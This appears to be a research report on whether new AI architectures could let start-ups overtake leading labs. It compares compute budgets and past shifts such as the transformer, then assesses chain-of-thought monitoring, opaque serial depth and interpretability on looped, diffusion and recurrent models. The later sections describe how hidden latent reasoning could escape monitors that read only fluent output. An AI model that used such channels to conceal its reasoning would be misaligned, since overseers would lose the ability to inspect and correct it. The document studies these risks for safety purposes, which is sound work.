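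Leaders rarely publish the size of their training runs. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The start-up could match it only by spending the full $1 billion on a single run, leaving nothing for experiments or staff. Epoch also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would cost about $9.5 billion at the prices in the table, so it is probably near the upper end of what a leader would attempt today. The start-up's final run would be between a tenth and a hundredth the size of a leader's.

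The gap in experiments is about as wide. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it used about half its computing for research and training and the rest to serve customers. In 2024 most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the 2025 split holds in 2026 and experiments take four fifths of the research half, OpenAI will spend about $20 billion on experiments this year, a hundred times the $200 million the start-up would spend. Counting chips gives a similar ratio. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, and the half used for research and training would be about 84 times the start-up's 10,400.

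More computing doesn't guarantee a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not considered markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found. This supports the entrants' belief that ideas matter. It may also explain why leaders spend so much on experiments, where they test ideas.

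### How large a gain the entrant would need

To match a leader with its final run, the start-up would need a method 10 to 100 times as efficient as the leader's. The looped design SMELT improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. At 2017 computing budgets, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. The start-up would therefore need a discovery about as important as the transformer, and would need it soon, because the required gain grows fivefold each year that the leaders' training runs keep growing on trend.

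The start-up might not recognise such a discovery. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in small tests, and could even do worse than the method it will eventually beat. A company with 10,000 chips therefore has fewer chances to spot such a method than one with 870,000.

The entrant may be in a better position than these numbers indicate, for three reasons. First, it doesn't have to match the leaders at everything, and their head start is much smaller in some fields, such as robotics. Second, a new method might do things that transformers can't do at any budget, and an efficiency ratio wouldn't measure that advantage. Third, the entrant could raise more than $1 billion. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled between January and October without a product on sale, and a convincing result would attract far more money. Still, half of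 OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is $25 billion, about four times Flapping Airplanes' valuation, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If Byrnes is right, the start-up has more money than it needs. A thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 is 2 × 10²² operations, and the start-up could afford about 13,000 training runs of that size. A less optimistic estimate is that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations while growing up, and the start-up could still afford more than 800 runs of that size.

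### Secrecy and copying

Suppose the start-up finds a method with a gain of 150 and the leader has 100 times as much computing. To match the start-up's model with the old method, the leader would need 1.5 times its present computing. Once the leader adopts the new method, it is 100 times ahead again. If the gain also doubles with every tenfold increase in computing, as it might for a method that resembles the transformer, the leader's gain is 600. Its advantage is then 100 × 600 ÷ 150, or 400 times, up from 100 times before the start-up's invention.

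The start-up therefore leads only until a rival has learned the method, reproduced it and completed a large training run. The first two steps can be quick if the method runs on ordinary chips. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results on many mathematics and coding tests, and published its method. However, DeepSeek had already been working on the problem and did not need a new kind of network. A method that depended on unfamiliar hardware or years of neuroscience would probably take longer to copy.

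A rival may also find the method independently. Forethought argues that growing budgets make this easier for methods whose benefit depends on scale. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. On this argument, a start-up working on a method that will matter greatly at large scale can expect the leaders to find it in their own experiments.

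Raising money makes secrecy harder. To get the next $10 billion, the founders have to show investors that the method works, and once rivals hear that it does, they know it is worth trying to find. A start-up that releases a product also reveals something through its price and speed. Some entrants do not plan to keep their methods to themselves. According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that Flapping Airplanes eventually plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. The leaders could then buy the technology instead of copying it.

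In Byrnes's scenario, a leader might copy the method too late, because it might still be reproducing the first impressive result when the superintelligent system appeared. But anyone who learned the method could use it, so the first group's lead would depend almost entirely on secrecy. Byrnes thinks even a group well ahead of everyone else would have at most months for extra caution.

### Results that would settle the matter

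The most useful evidence would be a set of training runs comparing a rival method with a well-tuned transformer at several computing budgets, such as 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. If the rival's gain grew with the budget, the leaders' data centres would give them a larger advantage under the new method than under the old one. If the gain stayed the same, a leader that copied the method would regain its old advantage. If it shrank, the method would be useful only for small models. At the prices in the table, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.9 million, so either AMI Labs or Flapping Airplanes could afford the whole set many times over.

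World models are harder to test this way because they don't predict text, so researchers can't compare their errors directly with a language model's. They would have to give both systems the same task, such as teaching a robot to handle unfamiliar objects, and measure how their success rates rise with more computing power and data.

To support Byrnes's claim, somebody would have to demonstrate a system that started with random settings, used no more computing power than a small company could buy, and learned several unfamiliar skills from about as much experience as a person needs. Running the same system with a hundred times as much computing power would then show how much the leaders' hardware still helped. If the system improved only slightly, the leaders would have lost their main material advantage.

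## Who led after earlier technical changes in AI

The transformer is the only technical change of the past decade that has clearly brought a new company to the front of AI. Google published it in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI, which was not quite seven years old, built the leading product on it, and Google took about three years to recover. People who expect new entrants to win can cite OpenAI's success, while those who expect the leaders to absorb a change can cite Google's recovery.

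| Change | First published | First used at scale | How long rivals took to release their own | Did a newcomer take the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019; as a chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google announced a chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT | Yes, for about three years |
| Mixture of experts | Academic researchers, 1991; Google's large-scale version, January 2017 | Reportedly OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Mistral 9 months, Google 11 months | No |
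| Reasoning models | OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024; DeepSeek published a method in January 2025 | OpenAI, September 2024 | Google 3 months, DeepSeek 4, Anthropic 5 | No |
| Text diffusion | University and Google researchers, 2021 | Inception, February 2025 | Google 3 months, with an experimental model | Not so far |
| Looped transformers | Researchers from Google and elsewhere, 2018 | Reportedly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Too early to tell | Not so far |

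Releasing the same kind of system is easier than matching its quality, which in Google's case took far longer than 68 days.

### Google's head start

Google was quick to use the transformer. In October 2018 its researchers released BERT, a transformer that interprets text but does not write it, and let anyone use the code. Google added BERT to Search on 25 October 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google deploys new NLP models, Cloud TPUs to make its search engine* (2019). In *Understanding searches better than ever before*, Google said it expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In one of its examples, a user asked whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa, and the old system ignored the word "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Some of the new models needed more computing power than ordinary hardware could provide,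 so Google ran them on chips it had designed.

Microsoft's leaders thought they were years behind in AI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, explained why in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a June 2019 email that later became a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Microsoft had the published design of the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, but still needed about six months to train a copy because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft announced its first investment in the company, of $1 billion, the following month.

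Meanwhile, OpenAI had been training larger and larger transformers to continue text. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Azoulay and colleagues cite reports that the service had more than 100 million monthly users by January. Google could have built something similar. It had a chatbot called LaMDA, and in April 2022 it had described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion learned numbers, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

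### Why Google waited

Most of the people involved say that Google was worried about releasing a bad chatbot. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in 2025 that the internal version still had many problems and that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). In December 2022, an employee asked whether Google was missing an opportunity, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation (Entrepreneur). John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also said that Google had not thought the chatbot was ready to be a product (ITPro, *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*).

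Google had reason to worry that a chatbot's mistakes would damage its reputation. In February 2023, an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT often made mistakes too, but OpenAI had no reputation for accurate search results to protect.

It is harder to say how much of this was concern for safety. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google gave safety as its reason for not releasing a chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas had built. They left in 2021 to found Character.AI. But Google's caution weakened once it had a competitor. According to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, Google's head of AI governance overruled her own team's risk assessment in March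 2023, shortly before Bard opened to the public. An employee had already begged colleagues not to launch it, in an internal message that almost 7,000 people saw.

Another possible explanation is Arrow's argument about what an incumbent has to lose. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, according to Fortune. A page of search results has room for several advertisements, while a chatbot gives one answer and leaves the user little reason to click on anything. None of the executives quoted here gave this as a reason for waiting, but they would have been unlikely to say so publicly even if it was one, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

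Google co-founder Sergey Brin comes closest to admitting that the company failed to see the importance of its own transformer research. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he told a Stanford audience that Google had not taken the transformer paper very seriously and had invested too little in the computing to scale it up. But in the same answer he said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", so Google cannot have missed the technology's importance entirely.

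The speed of Google's response also suggests that it had not failed to recognise the technology. ChatGPT's launch reportedly set off a "code red" inside the company. About ten weeks later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, which ran on the LaMDA model it already had (Fortune, 2023). Kasper could not have responded to Canon that quickly, because its engineers dismissed Canon's better aligner as a copy of their own. Google did misjudge how many people would want a chatbot that was often wrong. Pichai said that when ChatGPT came out he realised "the window had shifted".

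The Google case is better evidence for the incentive theory than for Henderson and Clark's. Google had search revenue and a reputation to lose. OpenAI had neither, so it could risk releasing something flawed to see what happened. Google's incentives shifted toward release once a rival moved first, as in models where an incumbent has more reason to innovate when someone else is more likely to do so.

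### How Google caught up

On 25 November 2025, a Bloomberg article in Fortune (2025) described Google as no longer behind, after its Gemini 3 model won praise for reasoning and coding. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive announced a "code red", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). By May 2026, Gemini had 900 million regular users, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

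Brin attributes the recovery to things Google had before ChatGPT. It had been designing AI chips for about 12 years, it had data centres that few companies could match in scale, and its researchers had worked on neural networks since long before the transformer. These are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and they kept their value while the company was behind. Google also merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. It brought Shazeer back in 2024 but lost him to OpenAI in June 2026.

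Google's recovery offers today's leaders limited reassurance. Advertising funded Google during the three years when it was second or third. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from their models, so a rival with a better design would take their income along with their position. They could live on investors' money for a while, and Anthropic has a great deal of it, but neither has a business like Google Search to fall back on. Google also did not regain its sole lead, and it now shares the top places with two companies founded after it bought DeepMind in 2014.

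### Reasoning models, experts and diffusion

The other changes, such as the move to reasoning models, spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek showed an early version of R1 in November, and Google released a reasoning model in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model on 24 February. R1 drew enormous attention, but OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December, so DeepSeek was still behind even though it had matched o1 within four months.

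Reasoning models did not need a new kind of network. DeepSeek made R1 by training one of its ordinary language models further with reinforcement learning. The leading developers already had such models and the chips to train them, so they could add this stage to the end of their existing training process.

Mixture-of-experts models change only one part of the network. They replace the transformer's feedforward module with many alternative versions, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. This is a modular change in Henderson and Clark's table, and no developer lost a leading position because of it. According to press reports, OpenAI used the design in GPT-4, though the company has never confirmed this. The French start-up Mistral released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and Google used the design in Gemini 1.5 two months later.

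In text diffusion, an entrant reached customers first. Inception launched its commercial model in February 2025, and Google showed an experimental one in May. Google has since released DiffusionGemma, which Engels, McDougall and colleagues describe in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). The model adapts Gemma 4, one of Google's ordinary language models, and keeps the same base transformer, but usually revises each block of text 12 to 16 times. Google therefore rebuilt the entrants' idea from its own parts within months. This was a low-effort way to prepare in case diffusion succeeded, but it is weak evidence of how Google would cope with a design that beat its main models, because diffusion has not yet done so.

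### Looped transformers waited eight years

*Universal Transformers* (2018) already described the main idea of looping. Its network passed each token through the same layer repeatedly and learned when to stop, so harder tokens could get more passes. Two of its authors, Łukasz Kaiser and Jakob Uszkoreit, had also co-written the original transformer paper. For years afterward, the leading developers kept adding ordinary layers.

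One possible reason is that looping can look bad in small tests. Raschka describes a 2025 design, Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a router sets how many passes each token gets. An ordinary transformer beat it at 135 million parameters, the smallest size tested. At larger sizes the looped version caught up and often did better, although the gap was small at the largest training budget. A team that tested only the smallest size would have dropped the idea, which is the danger Gundlach and colleagues warned about.

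Models closer to commercial use have tended to repeat their layers fewer times. A 2025 academic model with 3.5 billion parameters could run its shared layers up to 64 times. ByteDance's Ouro, from the same year, runs its layers four times, and Nanbeige's July 2026 model runs them twice. Nanbeige's researchers found that a third pass added little and made training slower and less stable.

In September 2026, about two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in the model. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would also be true of a model with more ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from that remark that Astra makes three or four passes. The post also suggests that the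 technique was adopted now because recurrent designs become more practical as developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning and less for the initial training. If the report is right, the idea had been public for eight years, and a leading developer adopted it before any entrant could use it to reach the frontier.

### Was any of these changes architectural in the economists' sense?

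If the network counts as the product, the transformer is a good candidate for what Henderson and Clark call an architectural innovation, because it joined mostly familiar parts in a new way. Researchers had been attaching attention to recurrent networks for translation since 2014. The transformer removed the recurrence and let attention carry all the information between positions. Henderson and Clark's theory would have predicted that Google would miss this change, but Google invented the transformer.

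Microsoft in 2019 fits the theory better. Scott admitted in his email that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain while they competed at playing games. He had overlooked the infrastructure they were building, which they later used for language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He also wrote that Microsoft's machine-learning experts sat in separate teams for search, vision and speech, each with only a very small core group working on deep learning. That structure made sense when each product needed its own system, but not when one large model could do many jobs. Scott warned that the groups would have to learn how to scale up even after they got more money. Microsoft's problem resembled that of the fan company whose motor and blade groups keep holding the wrong meeting. Unlike Kasper, Microsoft noticed in time and dealt with the problem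 partly by paying OpenAI to do the work.

The transformer is also hard to use as a test because Henderson and Clark's mechanism depends on a dominant design that has lasted long enough to shape a firm's routines. AI had no such design in 2017. Researchers used one kind of network for images and another for language, and changed both often. Azoulay and colleagues think the transformer may be the field's first dominant design, though they allow that the field may not have settled on one yet. If they are right, the leading developers have been forming the sort of habits that misled Kasper since 2017, and the first proper test will come when something replaces the transformer.

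### When the lead moves and the network stays the same

Anthropic's rise had no obvious connection with a new network design. Its Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 in Arena's user votes in March 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 came top of Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026. The top place changed hands often in between, and Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) observed that public opinion swings towards whichever company has just released an impressive model. Developers keep their designs secret, so an unannounced design change is possible. Some people speculated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was looped, but nobody has confirmed it.

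Training methods and data probably explain more of these swings than network design does. Raschka thinks training and data account for most of Astra's quality, even if the model is looped. A safety-focused developer could therefore lose its lead even if all its safety methods still worked, and the entrants' new architectures may not be the most likely cause.

### How much five cases can support

A newcomer took the lead after one of the five changes. If the changes are treated as independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5 to 72 per cent. But the changes were not independent. Shazeer, for instance, co-wrote both the transformer paper and Google's 2017 paper on mixtures of experts.

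Google researchers published early versions of most of these ideas, but other companies often brought them to market first. Even reasoning models draw partly on a January 2022 Google paper, which found that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. Its lead author, Jason Wei, moved to OpenAI the next year and worked on o1. This supports the entrants' case, since an incumbent that invents something is not necessarily the first to use it. In the incumbents' favour, no leader took more than a year to release its own version after a rival's product showed that an idea worked, whereas Xerox took almost eight years.

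That speed depended on the leaders' chips and data staying useful. Every design in the table runs on the kind of chip they already owned and learns mainly from the kind of text they had already collected. A looped or diffusion model would keep those advantages, so the record is a fair guide to what would happen if one of them succeeded. But no leading AI developer has yet had to respond to a rival whose method made the leader's chips or data much less useful, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen with world models that learn from video, or with a method that needs hardly any data.

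## Which safety methods work on a different architecture

A leading developer that adopts a looped or diffusion model can keep its chips and data, but some of its safety methods may stop working. Chain-of-thought monitoring needs the model to put its reasoning into words. Interpretability needs internal numbers that researchers know how to read. Testing and training need little more than observable behaviour, as long as the model doesn't change afterwards.

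### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer stores the internal numbers it computes for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. But a result from layer 10 is available only to layer 11 and above, and the top layer's result isn't stored. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls these stored results "depth-frozen". So if the model reaches the top layer before finishing a computation, it has to write the intermediate result as output tokens to keep working on it.

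This limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A transformer can compare thousands of words at once in a single pass, but that doesn't help with a task like a treasure hunt, where each clue gives the location of the next. Computer scientists widely believe that no practical amount of parallel work can solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning, in a few steps. If a harmful scheme needs that kind of planning, a transformer probably has to write some of it down.

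### Counting the steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a way to measure this limit. They define a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something people can read. To calculate it, they break the network down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens.

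The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

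The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so they count as one neuron toward the network's depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, so a much wider network is only slightly deeper. For example, adding 1,152 numbers takes only 11 steps.

Strictly, a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without a size limit, an enormous lookup table could make a deep model count as shallow.) Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from a circuit they know would work. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as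 many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length matters even less. In the small model, the maximum of 32,768 tokens accounts for 120 of the 4,490 steps.

Depth grows very differently in other designs. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens, and *D* is the network's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The last column assumes 50 layers, 131,072 tokens and a width of 4,096, so log₂ *T* is 17 and log₂ *D* is 12. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the results are useful for comparing designs but are not step counts for real models.

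| Design | How depth grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 50 × 29 = 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | 131,122 × 12 ≈ 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought, 10,000 steps | *L* × 10,000 × (log *T* + log *D*) | 50 × 10,000 × 29 = 14.5 million |
| Memory that people can't read and that lasts between conversations | No limit in these terms | None |

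Doubling the length of the text would raise the transformer's figure from 1,450 to 1,500 but would roughly double the recurrent network's. A recurrent network updates an internal summary at every token, so it can carry a line of reasoning through the whole text without putting any of it into words. With a latent chain of thought, each step also goes through all the layers again.

State-space models such as Mamba look like recurrent networks, but their depth is much closer to a transformer's because their calculations can be rearranged to take fewer sequential steps. For example, adding 131,072 numbers takes 131,071 steps with a running total, but only 17 rounds if you add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Mamba's designers restricted how it updates its summary to allow this kind of rearrangement, which makes training much faster. The restriction also limits how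 much hidden reasoning the model can do.

A mixture-of-experts model might be shallower than an ordinary transformer, but the evidence is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that estimates depth automatically and overstates it by about 28 per cent. It gave 4,096 steps for an example mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But when Engels and colleagues ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 models, it gave 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for a larger ordinary one. Other design details evidently matter as much as the use of experts.

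### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. If researchers count a latent chain of thought as readable because they have a tool that translates it, its depth falls from millions of steps to about that of a transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they read, and whether training pushed the model to use words as people do.

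Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more specific rule based on the second check. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or lists of internal numbers.
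- Developers have not retrained the model to use familiar tokens as a code for something else.

The last condition rules out systems that only seem to reason in English. For example, a developer could translate a model's internal state into fluent paragraphs after each pass and translate them back before the next. If the translation preserved everything, the paragraphs could be an arbitrary code for the hidden state.

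Sheffield and colleagues define a step more broadly than Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They count any calculation on two 32-bit values as one step, even if it combines several simple operations. Their method gives the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. Since the same model can have such different depth figures, a figure means little without the method used to calculate it.

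By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 steps. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling adds about 22 per cent a year, which would double depth every three or four years. A looped transformer that runs all its layers twice doubles depth immediately. If the design also lets early layers look up results that later passes stored for previous tokens, depth grows with the length of the text, as it does in a recurrent network. "Looped" can therefore describe a modest change or a drastic one, so a monitoring team would need to know which kind of looped model it had.

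### The full-bandwidth transformer

Slow training used to be a practical obstacle to latent reasoning. A transformer trains quickly because it can process every position in a passage at once. If each token depends on the finished internal state of the one before, the model has to process the passage in order, which is far slower. Researchers from Microsoft and two universities developed the full-bandwidth transformer, which avoids most of this slowdown.

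When an ordinary transformer chooses a token, it discards the top layer's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model represents each position with 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in all, so passing the whole state to the next step could carry up to about 1,000 times as much information. The full-bandwidth transformer combines this state with the chosen token and feeds both into the next step. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to generate a token.

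Wang and colleagues trained the model with the ordinary method for the first three-quarters of the run. Then they processed some passages two or three times, feeding the internal states from each pass into the next, so the model could still work on every position at once. With only one- and two-pass training, the model became unstable when it ran for many steps. Giving 3 per cent of the training batches a third pass fixed this. The procedure took 28 per cent more computing than ordinary training on the same text.

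The models tested had 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, a full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary transformer solved 68.4 per cent after training on the same amount of text and 70.1 per cent after training on a trillion tokens. On a coding test, the full-bandwidth model beat the first ordinary transformer but not the one trained on a trillion tokens. These gains are useful and the overhead is small, though nobody has published results for a model near the frontier.

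The effect on written reasoning is more worrying for monitoring. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning when it used the new channel, as one would expect if it kept some intermediate results in its internal state. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the training examples came from ordinary models and taught it to write everything out. If they are right, developers could preserve some readable reasoning through their choice of training examples, even when the architecture doesn't require it. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that training the model on its own answers might keep its reasoning short, and a developer that wanted to save money would have a reason to try this.

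Wang and colleagues note that their design does not increase the total depth of computation, while Sheffield and colleagues count it among the changes that increase opaque depth the most. Both are right. Suppose a model with 26 layers writes 1,000 tokens. The longest chain of computation runs through 26,000 layers in both an ordinary transformer and a full-bandwidth transformer. The chain has to pass through a written token every 26 layers in the ordinary transformer, but it can run entirely through the internal state in the full-bandwidth one. A monitor would still see 1,000 tokens of fluent writing and might have no sign that anything was missing.

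### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, Google's text diffusion model, is the best evidence so far that a large increase in theoretical depth does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. Depth here means the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without a readable intermediate result. DiffusionGemma revises a draft of 256 tokens in rounds. Each round passes on the draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the words the model is considering there. If those lists are unreadable, the model's depth is at most 608,016 steps, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it came from. If they are readable, its depth is at most 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times. The higher figure assumes 48 rounds, and the model usually needs about a third as many.

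To find out whether the lists were readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in them, keeping separate probabilities only for words the model gave more than a 3 per cent chance at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the removed information contributed little to its performance. They then looked at the remaining words in answers to 800 ordinary user requests. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85 per cent of these words matched, or were similar in meaning to, the final word at that position or a nearby one.

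They also tested whether a monitor could work out from DiffusionGemma's and Gemma 4's output how each model reached its answer. For example, they changed something in a prompt and checked whether the monitor could detect that this had affected the model's reasoning. The two models were about equally easy to monitor. But most of DiffusionGemma's answers spanned many drafts, which it writes one after another, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. A future model with longer drafts could do more of its reasoning inside a single draft.

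The model can work on a draft in an order that the finished text doesn't show. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning, it first wrote 9, then wrote the reasoning below it, and then went back and changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms, and only then replaced it, so someone reading the finished text would miss a step that the model needed.

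The experiment is good evidence that this version of DiffusionGemma keeps little hidden between rounds, but weaker evidence about later versions. The design pushes the lists towards the numbers that represent actual words, but Engels and colleagues warn that different training, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make them much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep, because nothing in its original training on human text taught it to use these lists as people use words. They also expect interpretability to work less well as such models grow. A developer could answer part of this objection by always running the model with the lists cut down, so that the missing information could not carry a hidden plan. The lists would still contain blends of several words, though, which count as unreadable under Redwood's rule.

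### How much assurance a low depth gives

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but a safety team wants to know how much a model actually does, which the measure can overstate or understate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores high mainly because it repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers. This rescaling adds about 12,200 steps, but it involves no learned weights and could not contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this is a flaw in their measure.

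The measure can also miss a real loss, because Redwood's figure stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. This is deliberate, since the measure is meant to be used before training begins, when a developer can still choose another design. For the same reason, the figure does not change if a model learns to do several written steps in a single pass.

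A more basic objection is that only a very low bound would give real assurance, because nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs or whether 4,490 is too few. Models are also learning to do more with the depth they have. Engels and colleagues cite recent work in which leading models combined two or three facts without writing anything down, and models can do increasingly difficult tasks this way. A bound that ruled out a certain kind of hidden planning in 2024 may not rule it out in 2027, even if the architecture stays the same.

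This objection is convincing against using depth as proof that a model is safe, but weaker against using depth to compare designs. Moving from a transformer to a long latent chain of thought would multiply the possible hidden reasoning by thousands, and no plausible counting error would hide a change that large. Smaller changes, such as a second or third pass, are harder to judge and are also the closest to commercial use. OpenAI's Astra, whose depth outside researchers dispute, falls in this range.

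Depth is also a poor measure for groups of models. If many agents exchanged internal states instead of English messages, the total amount of hidden reasoning could grow enormously, but the longest chain might not grow much if each agent already had a deep design. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation a group can do without readable text.

### Interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV

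If a model stops writing out its reasoning, developers will depend more on reading its internal numbers. Barez and colleagues found that researchers had developed and tested most of the tools for doing so on transformers. Some researchers have since tried the tools on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent network.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three techniques. One was *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal numbers. They found a pattern for each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusing requests and expressing a wish to survive, by comparing the model's internal numbers when its answers showed the behaviour with those when they did not. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer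 of similar size trained on the same text. Steering hardly affected flattery or refusal in either model. A larger RWKV model responded less strongly than a transformer on some behaviours, but more consistently.

Another technique, the *tuned lens*, translates the internal numbers at each layer into a prediction of the next token. It worked on both Mamba and RWKV, and the predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in a transformer.

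The remaining test is the closest to what a safety team would want. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then used only easy Alice questions to train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal numbers. On hard Bob questions, a standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so it could often find the right answer inside a model that was giving the wrong one. On modular addition and squaring, it did no better than guessing for either model. A related method for detecting when a model was behaving as it was trained to for Bob did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.84 on the transformer.

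Steering and probes show that information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced how Mamba recalls facts. They ran the model on the phrase "Michael Jordan professionally played", which leads to "basketball", and again with Pelé, which leads to "soccer". Then they copied internal numbers from the Jordan run into the Pelé run, one place at a time, to see which places brought back "basketball". Over 400 facts, the important places were the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers and the end of the phrase in the later layers, the same pattern as in transformers.

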